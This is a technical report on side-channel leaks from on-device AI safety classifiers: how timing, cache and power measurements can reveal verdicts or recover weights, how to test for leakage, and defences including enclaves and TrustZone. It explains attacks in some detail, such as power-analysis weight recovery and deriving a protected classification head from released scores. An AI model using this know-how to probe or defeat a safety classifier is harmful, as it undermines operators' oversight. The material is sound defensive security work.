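A classification head should be harder to observe because its calculation is so short. On the Raspberry Pi, the last layer took about 22.5 milliseconds to multiply 128,256 rows of weights by the same vector. A head for two outcomes can use a single row. At the same speed, that row would take about 0.18 microseconds, or roughly 90 of the 11.25 million samples in each trace. An observer without a trigger would have trouble finding such a short interval.

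However, the head's short running time protects only the head. Training a classifier makes the summary **x** differ between safe and unsafe items, and the layers that produce **x** run for much longer. Similarly, when Sanjaya and Mishra tried to identify training data, their attack on simple networks worked almost as well after they removed the final comparison of scores from the traces. ScaAR also recovered outputs without requiring its users to identify which operation leaked.

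Rare flags would cause many false alarms here too. ScaAR's best result for outputs was 93.7% accuracy. If an observer read verdicts that accurately, with errors equally likely for both verdicts, and the classifier flagged 5% of items, only about 44% of the observer's "flagged" readings would be right.

### Recovering weights and measuring from a distance

An owner with a probe is more likely to be trying to recover weights that the manufacturer has encrypted or isolated. The usual method is to submit known inputs, predict the power use for every possible value of a weight, and see which prediction best fits the measurements.

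Suppose a chip multiplies an input by a secret weight and writes the product into an empty register. If the weight is 3, the inputs 3 and 5 produce 9 (1001 in binary) and 15 (1111), which switch two and four bits. If the weight is 5, they produce 15 (1111) and 25 (11001), which switch four and three bits. Switching more bits uses more power, so higher power for the input 5 suggests a weight of 3, and higher power for the input 3 suggests a weight of 5. On a real chip, other activity obscures this difference, so the attacker needs many power traces.

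BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack, recovered weights from an image network on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. It needed millions of traces from a probe very close to the chip. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved on the attack using a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, and the GPU's dedicated matrix units, which multiply the same weight by 16 inputs at once. It modelled the power of all 16 results together, whereas BarraCUDA modelled only one.

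With the probe at the exposed chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but both figures are far below BarraCUDA's. By combining three moments in each trace, they reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000. They made the task easier by setting three of every four inputs to zero, so that only one weight mattered at a time. They note that an attacker cannot choose inputs this way for a language model, because the model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

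An attacker may not need to extract all of a model's billions of weights, which would be a huge task. Horvath and colleagues note that many developers adapt an openly published model by changing a small share of its weights, and only those are secret. A safety classifier could have even fewer secret weights. If a company adds a private classification head to a published network, the attacker can calculate **x** for any input, and only the few thousand numbers in **w** remain unknown. Those numbers would still be hard to measure because the head's calculation is so short.

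Distance weakens the signal considerably. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with glass in between. They targeted one weight in each of three parts of Llama 3.2 and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. After 2 million traces, the true values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The researchers do not yet consider the attack practical.

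The length of an answer was much easier to measure. The antenna signal showed a separate burst for each token the model generated. Liu and colleagues also saw longer traces for longer answers when they held a probe near a Raspberry Pi 5. Someone nearby might therefore be able to tell a long answer from a request the classifier blocked, without recovering any of the numbers inside either model. The range would probably be much shorter for a phone, since a phone draws a few watts and a card like the RTX 4090 can draw several hundred. The test also ran 32 copies of the input at once, while a phone usually handles one request at a time.

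## How to measure the leak and reduce it

How much a classifier leaks depends on the chip, the software and the observer, so a builder cannot infer it from published attacks and has to measure it. The basic test compares side-channel readings from items that the classifier flags with readings from items that it judges safe. If the items are otherwise alike and the readings differ by more than chance would explain, the signal carries information about the verdict.

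### Setting up the test

The builder first chooses an observer and decides what it can run, which clocks and counters it can read, and how often it can measure the same item. On a phone, the observer is usually an ordinary app that times its own small jobs on the accelerator. The test is worth repeating with a stronger observer, such as one that can read the classifier's own log of start and finish times. If the log shows a difference that the app cannot detect, the leak exists and a better attack may expose it later.

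Next, the builder collects flagged and safe items that match in length and shape. *SPARC* (2026), which describes a way to find power leaks in processor designs before manufacture, uses pairs of simulations that differ only in the secret key, so any difference between the groups must come from the key. A verdict is harder to isolate because the builder cannot set it directly. It depends on the item, and flagged items may be longer than safe ones or contain more pictures. The builder should therefore pair each flagged text with a safe text of the same number of tokens, and each flagged picture with a safe one of the same width and height.

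A developer who controls the threshold can make an even closer comparison by judging the same item at two thresholds, one below its score and one above. This changes the verdict but none of the computation before it, so any difference must come from what the software does after the verdict. The comparison misses leaks that arise earlier, for example from an early exit, so the developer still needs the matched pairs.

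The builder then measures the items in random order. A phone warms up during a long test and slows its processors, so if all the flagged items came first, the safe ones would seem slower for a reason unrelated to the verdict. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) alternated between their two groups in *Beyond TVLA* to limit this drift. Random order also guards against a background task that happens to recur in step with a regular alternation.

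The program that takes the readings should not have access to the labels. If it writes a longer log entry for flagged items, for instance, the entry can disturb the cache before the next reading. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) suggest randomly mixing flagged and unflagged items and hiding the labels from the program, as some timing tests already do.

### Comparing the two groups

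Engineers usually compare the groups with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each group, m is the average reading, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings vary) and n is the number of readings. Suppose flagged items take 105 milliseconds on average and safe ones take 100, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and 336 readings in each group. Then t = 5 / √(400/336 + 400/336), or about 3.2.

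Testers customarily report a leak when t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Without a leak, a single comparison of two large groups would give such a value only about 6.8 times in a million, according to Mikulec and colleagues. The threshold is strict because testers developed it for power traces, where they compare the groups at each of thousands of points. A running time is one number per item, so a builder can reasonably use the ordinary 5% level, which has a threshold of 1.96. The example above would count as a leak with a threshold of 1.96 but not with 4.5.

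The builder should choose the number of readings before starting. To detect a gap Δ in noise with standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 2σ² (a + b)² / Δ²

readings. Here a is the threshold for t, and b depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 90% power, b is 1.28. A gap of 5 milliseconds in 20 milliseconds of noise therefore requires

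n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 5² ≈ 336

readings per group at the 5% level. The number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Gap in 20 ms of noise | Readings per group, 5% level | Readings per group, threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 84 | 267 |
| 5 ms | 336 | 1,070 |
| 1 ms | 8,400 | 26,700 |

The formula requires an estimate of the noise. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for timing tests that estimates this noise from a small pilot run and then calculates how many measurements the full test needs.

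A large t shows that a leak exists, but not that it is useful. With 10,000 readings per group, the same 5-millisecond gap gives a t of about 18, but an observer with a single reading would guess the verdict correctly only 55% of the time if half the items were flagged. If the classifier flagged 5% of items, an item with a slow reading would have only a 6% chance of having been flagged, up from 5% before the reading.

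A trained distinguisher, a small model that predicts the verdict from the readings, measures more directly than the t-test what an observer could learn. It can combine time, memory delays and power, whereas the t-test considers one measurement at a time. The builder has to test it on new items, not just new readings of the items it trained on, because otherwise it may succeed by recognising particular texts. Researchers often report the result as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the distinguisher rates a random flagged item as more likely to be flagged than a random safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

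Mutual information measures the leak in bits and accounts for how rare flags are, so a builder can use it to compare channels. However, estimates from small samples are too high. If a builder sorts 200 readings into 20 time ranges, the estimate will be about 0.07 bits even when nothing leaks. The builder can shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation to see how much of the estimate is due to chance.

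Finally, the builder repeats the test on a second phone of the same model and on a phone under load. A distinguisher trained on one phone should be tested on the other, because an attacker usually has to practise on a different device from the victim's. Load can hide a leak, as video calls did in the tests of Apple's system-level cache. It can also create one, because when memory is full the phone may have to read the generative model from storage after a "safe" verdict but not after a block.

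### How a test can mislead

A difference in prompt length can be mistaken for an effect of the verdict. Suppose that flagged prompts average 80 tokens, safe ones average 40, and each token adds a millisecond. The groups then differ by an average of 40 milliseconds even if the verdict has no effect. Comparing prompts of the same length removes this error, but a real observer sees prompts of all lengths. If flagged prompts are longer in everyday use, running time helps that observer guess the verdict. The builder should therefore also test a sample of ordinary prompts and report the two results separately.

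Comparing many points can produce false alarms even when nothing leaks. In a trace of 20,000 points, a threshold of 4.5 gives an average of 0.14 false alarms. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) cites work that handles this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20,000 points and an overall rate of 5%, the threshold rises to about 4.7.

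Checking the result while the test is still running has a similar effect. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis demonstrated this by randomly labelling electromagnetic recordings of an encryption routine, so that every alarm had to be false. A single check at the end raised an alarm in 0% to 4.7% of runs, depending on the recording, while checks after every 1,000 traces raised one in 2.7% to 12.9% of runs. Builders can randomly label their own readings to find out how often their whole procedure gives a false alarm.

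The two researchers also tried a test that lets them check the result as often as they like. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the label of each new trace. If nothing leaks, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. On recordings with noise added to make the leak faint, the test needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a fixed-length test. When the leak was strong, the gambler typically reached 20 units after 2% to 8% of a planned 4,096 traces.

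Readings taken close together can also be correlated, because they share a temperature, a clock speed and the contents of a cache. If ten consecutive readings give only as much information as one independent reading, the builder needs 3,360 readings per group instead of 336. An earlier timing tool reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that researchers could not find in the code. Dunsche and colleagues re-examined the data and found that the readings were strongly correlated, which probably explains the report. Their own tool accounts for such correlation.

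That tool also lets users set a size below which a timing gap does not count, because a large enough sample will reveal differences too small to matter. Users need to justify the threshold they choose, since Dunsche and colleagues cite one view that gaps under 100 nanoseconds are harmless and another that a single clock cycle can be detected over a local network.

Welch's t-test can also miss a real leak because it compares averages, so it will not reliably detect a difference in spread between two groups with the same average. Mikulec and colleagues tested a small digit-recognition network defended by shuffling, which means it performed its multiplications in a new random order on every run. With 25,000 power traces per group, t stayed below the detection threshold of 4.5 throughout one of the comparisons, but a test that compares whole distributions crossed its own threshold at three of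 108,300 points.

Three points alone would be weak evidence, since chance would produce 0.7 on average, but the team used the two strongest to recover eight bits of one of the network's weights. They could not do this with the points chosen by the t-test. The experiment is also evidence that shuffling alone does not protect weights.

Passing a leakage test applies only to the inputs and number of traces tested, as *Rosita++* (2021) points out. *F-BLEAU* (2019) reports that two leak-detection tools gave different results on the same padded timing data, probably because about 1,000 examples were too few for the more conservative tool to report a leak.

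### Making every item cost the same

If a test finds a leak in running time, the most direct remedy is constant work, in which the classifier does the same computation for every item. A cascade shows how much this can cost. Suppose that the first check takes 20 milliseconds for every item, and the second takes 150 milliseconds for the 5% of items that the first finds doubtful. The average is

20 + 0.05 × 150 = 27.5 milliseconds

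If every item goes through both checks, each takes 170 milliseconds, about six times the average, and the battery drains faster too.

As a compromise, the classifier could send a random 20% of the clear items to the second check as decoys, along with the doubtful ones. The average time would rise to 56 milliseconds, and only 21% of the items that reached the second check would be doubtful. The classifier has to make the same choice each time it sees an item. Otherwise, an attacker could submit the item several times and see whether it always goes to the second check. Mohammadi and colleagues list such dummy operations as a defence against timing and cache channels, but say they require a lot of computation.

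Doing the same amount of work for every item also requires every input to be the same size. On the Intel machine that Hadad and Guri tested, making a portrait picture take as long as a square one would add 126% to its processing time. A builder can reduce the added time by using a few standard sizes instead of one, but an observer then learns which of those sizes was used for each item.

For a classifier that writes text, the equivalent remedy is a verdict of fixed length. A one-token verdict takes the least compute. If the classifier has to write a rationale, it can pad every rationale to the same number of tokens, at about 43 milliseconds per token on the GPU that Na used. Padding from an average of 238 tokens to 300 would add nearly three seconds to the average judgment. A fixed length does not hide which words the classifier wrote, because the table lookups and power use can still vary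 with the words.

Even if the classifier does the same amount of work on every prompt, the generative model still stays idle after a block. To hide this, a device could run the model on a harmless stand-in prompt and discard the text. This would add little work because blocks are rare. If the classifier blocks 5% of prompts, the stand-ins add about 5% to the total work of generating text. The discarded text would have to vary in length as real answers do. The user could still see the refusal at once, since the stand-in would run in the background.

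Batching processes several items as one job, so an observer sees only their combined resource use. It suits scanning a photo library but not a chat, where each prompt would have to wait for others because a batch of one hides nothing. The combined resource use may still show roughly how many items the classifier flagged.

Even perfectly constant work leaves the power and electromagnetic channels open to someone with a probe.

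### Delaying the answer

Instead of doing extra work, a system can finish early and hold the answer back. In the example cascade, it would release every verdict after 170 milliseconds. This uses almost no extra energy, but it changes only what the requesting app can measure:

| Design | Time until the verdict appears | Time the accelerator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cascade | 20 or 170 ms | 20 or 170 ms |
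| Delayed release | 170 ms | 20 or 170 ms |
| Equal work | 170 ms | 170 ms |

Delayed release helps when the observer can only send requests and wait for replies. A co-resident program that times its own jobs on the accelerator can still tell doubtful items from clear ones just as easily.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) defends against an attacker who is a customer of a cloud service. Servers often keep the key-value cache from earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same words. The reply then starts sooner, so an attacker can send guesses at another customer's prompt and see which one gets a fast reply. With Mirage, the GPU works at full speed, but the server delays a suspicious reply so that its timing looks like that of a reply that did not use the cache. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would make the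 next few arrive in a burst.

On Llama-3-8B, a reply normally started after about 150 milliseconds, and after 418 when the defence was active. Yan and Zhang first tried a shorter delay that imitated the usual spread of slow replies, but a distinguisher still reached an AUC of 0.67. They had to delay nearly every reply to the slow end of the range to bring the AUC down to 0.53. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, that padding has to reach the slow end, which removes most of the cache's benefit. A classifier that delays its verdicts also has to pad to the slow end, because padding to the average time would leave the slowest items exposed.

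Yan and Zhang convert the AUC of 0.53 into a remaining leak of at most 0.06 bits per attempt. This figure is better treated as an estimate than as an upper bound, because a stronger distinguisher may detect more leakage. Distinguishers that used the timing of every token reached an AUC of up to 0.63 on a larger model.

Mirage protects a server's cache and explicitly leaves hardware side channels out of scope, so it would not hide a classifier's activity from another app on the same phone.

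### Separating caches and restricting measurements

Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of a cache, so that one program cannot push out another's data. This stops Prime+Probe between partitions but leaves each program with less cache. A server can similarly give each user a separate key-value cache, but it then has to repeat some computation. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

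Partitioning a GPU may not stop all leakage between its users. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues studied Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that can divide its cache and processing units among several users. They confirmed that one user could not push another's data out of the cache. But whenever one user started a small GPU program, called a kernel, certain memory reads by the other users became slower. A language model starts many kernels for each token, so the team could use these slowdowns to time how long an answer took to generate. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they inferred the exact length 97.4% of the time.

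Combining the model's work into fewer, longer kernels would weaken this signal but would take a lot of engineering. The measurements apply to a model that handles one prompt at a time, as is usual on a phone. If the model processed several prompts in a batch, an observer could see a set of lengths but could not tell which prompt each belonged to.

The same study shows that restricting access to hardware counters does not stop the leak. The team first noticed the effect with Nvidia's profiler, which reads these counters and which ordinary users normally cannot run. They then detected it without the profiler, by timing their own memory reads. Restricting the counters removes the easiest way to observe the leak, but it also takes a useful tool away from honest developers and leaves in place the shared hardware that causes the leak.

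Coarser clocks offer only limited protection. If an app can read only a clock that ticks every 100 milliseconds, but its measurements start at random moments between ticks, the average of many readings is still correct, though noisier. Detecting the 5-millisecond gap in the earlier example would take at most about 2,400 readings per group, roughly seven times as many as before. A program can also make its own clock by counting in a loop. Coarse clocks help more when the observer gets only one reading, because they make a single reading of a short event much less informative.

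Similarly, an operating system could report average power over one minute instead of several readings per second. If generating an answer adds 3 watts for ten seconds, it raises that average by half a watt, which other activity may or may not hide. A classifier that adds 3 watts for 20 milliseconds raises it by only a thousandth of a watt. Averaging can therefore hide the classifier's check, but not always whether an answer followed. None of these restrictions prevent someone from measuring the device with a probe.

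### Adding noise and limiting queries

Random delays make each reading less reliable, but an observer can average them out. Suppose the classifier adds a random delay of between 0 and 139 milliseconds to each item. The total noise rises from 20 to about 45 milliseconds, and an observer needs about 1,680 readings per group instead of 336. The attack takes five times as long, but users wait an extra 69 milliseconds on average. Having the classifier do equal work on every item would remove the 5-millisecond gap and add at most about 5 milliseconds. Random noise makes sense mainly when the builder does not know where the leak comes from or cannot remove it.

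Noise from other programs has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues measured how fast two cooperating programs could communicate through the leak in the H100. The rate was 1.30 kilobits per second when one other program was starting 1,000 kernels a second, and 0.77 when two others were each starting 3,000. A busy device can therefore slow such a channel considerably without protecting the classifier's verdict.

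A limit on queries keeps the observer from collecting enough readings to average out the noise. Chu and colleagues list published attacks on shared server caches that needed about 113 to 306 requests to recover each token. Mirage allows each user one new guess at how a sensitive prompt continues and starts delaying replies at the second. Its count of guesses falls over time, so a user who stops after two quick guesses gets normal speed back after a little over two minutes.

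By default, Mirage does not count exact repeats, because they test no new guess. A limit for a safety classifier should count them, since an attacker removes noise by measuring the same item many times. The limit also has to apply to each app, and ideally to all apps from one developer combined, because an attacker could otherwise divide the measurements among several apps. A low limit would break some honest apps, such as a photo app that may need thousands of verdicts in a day, but a limit high enough to allow that would give little protection.

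No limit of this kind affects an app that submits nothing and only watches while the user writes prompts elsewhere.

### Protecting the arithmetic

Masking is the classical defence against power and electromagnetic measurements. The chip combines each sensitive number with a random one before computing and removes the random part at the end, so the signal no longer depends directly on the data. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this adds delay and moderately increases power use. Another defence, balanced logic, switches the same number of bits in every operation but takes up more space on the chip. Both usually have to be designed into the hardware, so someone building a classifier for an existing phone cannot add them.

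In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that works on Google's Edge TPU, a small neural-network accelerator already on sale. They trained several interchangeable versions of each layer's weights and chose among them at random on every run. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the protected networks took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run.

In a small digit-recognition network with two versions of each layer, the highest t value fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. Kurian and colleagues attribute the small drop in the first layer to leakage from the input, and they state that the method protects weights and not inputs. The method would therefore help a company keep a classifier's weights secret, but do little to protect a user's prompt or picture.

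The protection for weights is also partial. According to the team's analysis, changing versions adds variation without changing the average difference between the groups, so an attacker can compensate by collecting more traces. Restoring a t of 312 in the second layer would take about 9.5 times as many. The strongest setting, with eight versions, brought t below 4.5 for most of the second layer, while the first layer still peaked at 42. But that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, 42 corresponds to about 94 in the larger test.

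### Repeating the test

After applying a remedy, the builder repeats the test with the same observers and at least as many readings, because a smaller sample can turn a failure into a pass without any change in the device. The new test should also cover channels the remedy was not meant to affect. For example, if the cascade now holds every verdict until 170 milliseconds, the test should find no gap in response time but the same gap in occupancy as before.

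If the new test finds no timing gap, the builder can still calculate how large a gap it could have missed. With 336 readings per group and 20 milliseconds of noise, the margin of error at the 95% level is about 3 milliseconds in either direction, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to 3 milliseconds. Reducing the margin to 1 millisecond takes about 3,070 readings per group. An update to the operating system, the accelerator's driver or either model can change the timing, so developers should run the test before each release.

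## What trusted execution environments and security chips guarantee

A classifier that does the same amount of work for every item still keeps its weights and the user's prompt in ordinary memory. An attacker who takes over the operating system can read both without using a side channel. Isolation hardware prevents such direct reads by making some memory inaccessible to the operating system. It may also weaken side channels, but manufacturers' claims about this vary considerably.

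A phone or laptop may have a security chip with its own processor, a trusted execution environment on the main processor, and an accelerator with a protected mode. Manufacturers built these for much smaller jobs than running a language model, such as protecting cryptographic keys and recognising faces.

### Security chips

A security chip runs its own software on its own processor, so apps never share a core with it. Apple's version, the Secure Enclave, is a separate part of the main chip in iPhones, iPads and recent Macs. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the Enclave should keep user data secure even if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system. It protects Face ID and Touch ID data and the keys to stored files.

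Apple says the Secure Enclave's dedicated processor helps prevent side-channel attacks by software on the same core, and that its lower clock speed helps protect against attacks that use the clock or power supply. Apple also says it designed the enclave's encryption units to resist timing and power analysis. This last claim is stronger than the others, but it covers only encryption, not other calculations on the enclave's processor.

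Samsung makes stronger claims for its own version, which it has built into selected Galaxy devices since the S21. According to Samsung's *Knox Vault*, the chip protects data even if an attacker completely controls the main processor, and it resists attacks that measure processing time, power use or emissions. Sensors monitor for unusual temperatures, voltages and laser light, and the separate storage chip erases itself if it detects an attack. The components have passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories test security products.

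On Pixel phones, the security chip is physically separate from the main chip. Google (2021) introduced the Titan M2 with the Pixel 6. Google later announced that the chip had passed evaluation against the same Common Criteria profile that Samsung cites. According to 9to5Google, Google also promoted the chip's protection against electromagnetic analysis and against voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply to cause errors.

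The Pixel 11, which Google announced in August 2026, has a Titan M3 security chip, the first new Titan in roughly five years (Triggs, 2026, *Is the Pixel 11's Tensor G6 actually a good upgrade*). The chip uses cryptography designed to withstand future quantum computers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new Tensor G6 brings performance, efficiency, and post-quantum security*. This cryptography strengthens the checks on the phone's software but does not affect timing or power leaks. Microsoft's Pluton, a security processor inside the main chip of many Windows laptops, guards keys and helps check the computer's software.

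An evaluation of any of these chips covers only the chip, not a classifier that runs on the NPU of the same phone.

### Secure boot and memory encryption

Secure boot makes sure that a processor starts only software its maker approved. It relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A signature shows that whoever holds a particular secret key approved that hash. In the Secure Enclave, the process runs as follows:

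1. The main processor's startup program sets aside a region of main memory for the enclave.
2. The enclave starts from code that Apple fixed in the chip during manufacture. This code switches on encryption for the region.
3. The main processor sends over the enclave's operating system. The fixed code copies it into the protected region, computes its hash and checks Apple's signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the enclave starts the operating system. If not, the enclave stays unusable until the chip resets.

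In the third step, the enclave copies the file before checking it, because an attacker who controlled the main processor could otherwise swap in another file after the check. On newer chips, the enclave also ties some of its keys to the hash, so a different operating system cannot use them. The approved software may still contain mistakes.

The Secure Enclave uses part of the device's main memory, so it has to protect that part from everything else connected to the memory. Each time the device starts, the enclave creates a random key. When it writes a block of data, a hardware unit encrypts the block and computes a tag from the contents and the key. When the enclave reads the block back, the unit checks the tag before decrypting. If someone has altered the block, the tag won't match, and the enclave refuses all requests until the device restarts.

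An attacker could still try to replace a block with an older copy and that copy's valid tag, which could undo an update if the block held a classifier's threshold. To prevent this, each block since the A11 chip of 2017 has also carried a number that changes with every write. The enclave protects these numbers with a tree of further checks and keeps the top of the tree in memory on the chip, where an attacker cannot replace it.

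Encryption hides what the memory contains, but not how much the processor reads or when.

### A protected mode of the main processor

Arm TrustZone, the usual trusted execution environment on Android phones, gives the CPU two states rather than adding a separate processor. In the normal state, the CPU runs Android and its apps, and in the secure state it runs a small operating system with a few approved programs. Software can switch states only through a monitor that has more privileges than either operating system.

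*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hardware separates the secure state from the normal state. A memory controller can reserve up to eight regions of memory for the secure state, and each must be contiguous. Another controller reserves whole devices, such as a fingerprint reader. When the CPU is in the normal state, the memory controller blocks it from reading reserved regions.

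TrustZone protects against apps and against a compromised Android kernel. It does not encrypt memory, so anyone who can read the memory chips directly can see their contents. The secure and normal states also take turns on the same CPU cores, which gives attackers more opportunity for cache and timing attacks than a separate security chip does. Wang and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope for their design, and they cite published attacks on TrustZone and separate defences against them.

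Some phones combine these forms. Since the Pixel 6, Google's phones have had a security core in the main chip, with its own processor and memory, in addition to TrustZone and the Titan chip. Google runs Trusty, its open-source secure operating system, in both TrustZone and the security core.

### A protected mode of the accelerator

Face ID turns pictures of a face into a list of numbers, which requires fast, private arithmetic. In the A11 to A13 chips, the Secure Enclave had its own neural hardware for this. Since the A14 and M1, it has used the main Neural Engine instead. Apple says that a hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary and secure work and resets it at each switch. The secure work uses a separate encryption key and its own range of memory.

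The online guide chapter *Security and isolation* reconstructs from Apple's software how the engine switches to a secure program. The engine finishes its pending work and closes its queues, and then its firmware turns the power off and on again. This clears the engine before the secure program starts, and the same reset afterward clears it before the next program runs. These resets would prevent a failure like LeftoverLocals, in which GPU programs could read data left behind by earlier ones.

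Because secure mode separates programs only in time, it hides their data but not the fact that the engine is occupied.

Apple's newer chips add exclaves, isolated components that the kernel can call but whose memory it cannot read. A monitor with more privileges than the kernel enforces this by tracking what each page of memory is for and what may use it. Apple's *Operating system integrity* documents the monitor, which runs on the A15, the M2 and later chips, but does not document exclaves. Most of what is public about exclaves comes from researchers who reverse-engineered the software.

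Steffin and Classen (2025) found in *Modern iOS Security Features* that exclaves on iPhones mainly control the microphone, the camera, their indicator lights and some Neural Engine functions. Only processes with special permissions from Apple can call exclaves. On an M4 Mac mini with macOS 15.4.1, every call the researchers tried returned an error saying the system did not support it. Support has since spread, and RECON's conference talk *Beyond XNU* (2026) covers exclaves on both iOS and macOS.

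According to *Security and isolation*, a neural network's program on the M5 chip loads and runs on the engine inside an exclave component. The component can reach only seven separate address spaces for its clients and 32 regions of memory. It also prevents programs without special permission from reading the engine's performance counters, but an observer can still time its own jobs.

### Whether a classifier fits

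Take a classifier with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Its weights take up 0.5 gigabytes, and its intermediate results need some more. For every token it reads, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A 500-token item therefore takes about

500 × 2 × 10⁹ = 10¹²

operations, or a trillion.

A security chip is too slow to run the classifier. Manufacturers do not publish how much arithmetic their chips can do, but even at an assumed billion operations per second, classifying one item would take about 17 minutes. Memory is less of a barrier, since the Secure Enclave and Knox Vault can both use the phone's main memory. But manufacturers offer apps only fixed services on these chips, mostly for keys and for checking the user's identity, so an outside developer can't install a classifier there. The chip can still guard the key that decrypts the classifier's weights.

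TrustZone can hold the model if the phone sets aside enough memory, but speed depends on whether the secure state can use the NPU. On the development board that Wang and colleagues used, the CPU took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The NPU was 12.5 times as fast. If processing time is proportional to the number of parameters, a classifier with 1 billion parameters would take about 20 seconds on the CPU and 1.6 on the NPU. A flagship phone would be faster on both.

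The NPU was only 1.3 times as fast at generating text. A classifier that gives a one-token verdict spends nearly all its time processing its input, so it gains much more from the NPU than one that generates a long rationale.

The phone also has to load the weights into protected memory. For 0.5 gigabytes of weights, the same measurements imply that it would take about 0.26 seconds to clear a continuous region of memory, 0.25 seconds to read the encrypted file from storage and 0.05 seconds to decrypt it, or 0.56 seconds in all. A phone could avoid this wait by permanently reserving the memory, about 4% of the total on a phone with 12 gigabytes.

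| Where the classifier runs | Room for 0.5 GB | Speed | Who can install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip | Possible in principle | Far too slow | The chip's or phone's maker |
| TrustZone, CPU only | Yes | Slow | The phone's maker and its partners |
| TrustZone with the NPU | Yes | Practical | The phone's maker, after changing the NPU's driver |
| Apple's Neural Engine, in secure mode or an exclave | Probably | Practical | Apple |

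A small image classifier is a much easier case. One with 5 million 8-bit parameters would need 5 megabytes and could run on the CPU inside TrustZone.

The smallest devices have far less secure memory. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) work with microcontrollers whose version of TrustZone has only tens of kilobytes. The weights in this example are nearly 8,000 times the size of a 64-kilobyte secure memory.

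### Running a language model in TrustZone

Phones normally assign the NPU to the normal state, where camera and photo apps use it. Wang and colleagues built a system that lets the normal and secure states take turns using the NPU. The obvious design, with a complete copy of the NPU's driver (the software that controls it) in each state, would put about 60,000 lines of code in the secure state on their board. A flaw in any of those lines could expose that state. Restarting the driver at each switch also takes 32 milliseconds.

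They instead left the ordinary driver in charge of scheduling and power and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts and finishes protected jobs. To run a language model job on the NPU, the secure driver places an empty job in the ordinary queue as a marker. When the marker's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver locks normal software out of the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to end, gives the NPU access to protected memory and runs the real job. It then returns the NPU to the ordinary driver.

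The secure driver opens the protected memory only once no jobs from ordinary apps remain on the device, because a leftover job could copy the weights. The driver also numbers its jobs, so a hostile operating system cannot repeat them or run them out of order.

To save memory, the system loads most of the weights when a request arrives and releases them afterwards. A dense model always uses its layers in the same order, so the system can load and decrypt later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones. It can also keep the first few layers in protected memory between requests to avoid a delay at the start.

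The team tested four 8-bit models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than on an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage, depending on the model and the task. After that, the models generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Sharing the NPU with the secure state slowed other apps using it by at most 3.8% more than ordinary sharing did.

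The relative delay is much larger when the baseline is an unprotected model already in memory. For short chat prompts, the added wait was 2.5 to 3.7 times the unprotected model's total wait, because loading the weights took longer than processing the prompt. A safety classifier runs on every request, and many requests are short, so it would be better to keep it in protected memory.

The design protects the model's owner more than its user. The prompt comes from an app in the normal state, so a compromised operating system can read it before it reaches the secure state. The running time of every protected job is also visible to the ordinary driver. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the timing may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. That addresses model theft, which is their concern, but a difference in running time is enough to reveal a classifier's verdict.

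As a shortcut, the system loads every expert in a mixture of experts and every layer of an early-exit network, whether or not the input needs them. Wang and colleagues list this as a drawback, but it could help with privacy because the pattern of loading does not depend on the prompt, although the time spent computing still can.

### Splitting a model between protected and open hardware

If a whole model does not fit in protected memory, a developer can put only its sensitive part there and run the rest on ordinary hardware. A classification head is an obvious candidate. A head with 2,048 two-byte weights takes up 4 kilobytes, which fits even in a microcontroller's secure memory.

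The open part processes the user's words in ordinary memory, so splitting the classifier does not hide the prompt from a compromised operating system or protect the table lookups that cache attacks exploit. The open part also produces **x**, the summary that the head turns into a score, so an owner with full control can read **x** for any item.

This can give away the protected weights too. If the head returns a score s, rearranging its formula gives

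ln(s / (1 − s)) = **w** · **x** + b

The owner knows s and **x**, so each item gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant b. With 2,048 weights, 2,049 suitable items would determine the whole head, apart from rounding errors. If the head returns only a verdict, an attacker needs many more items. A developer who protects only the head should therefore never let it release the score.

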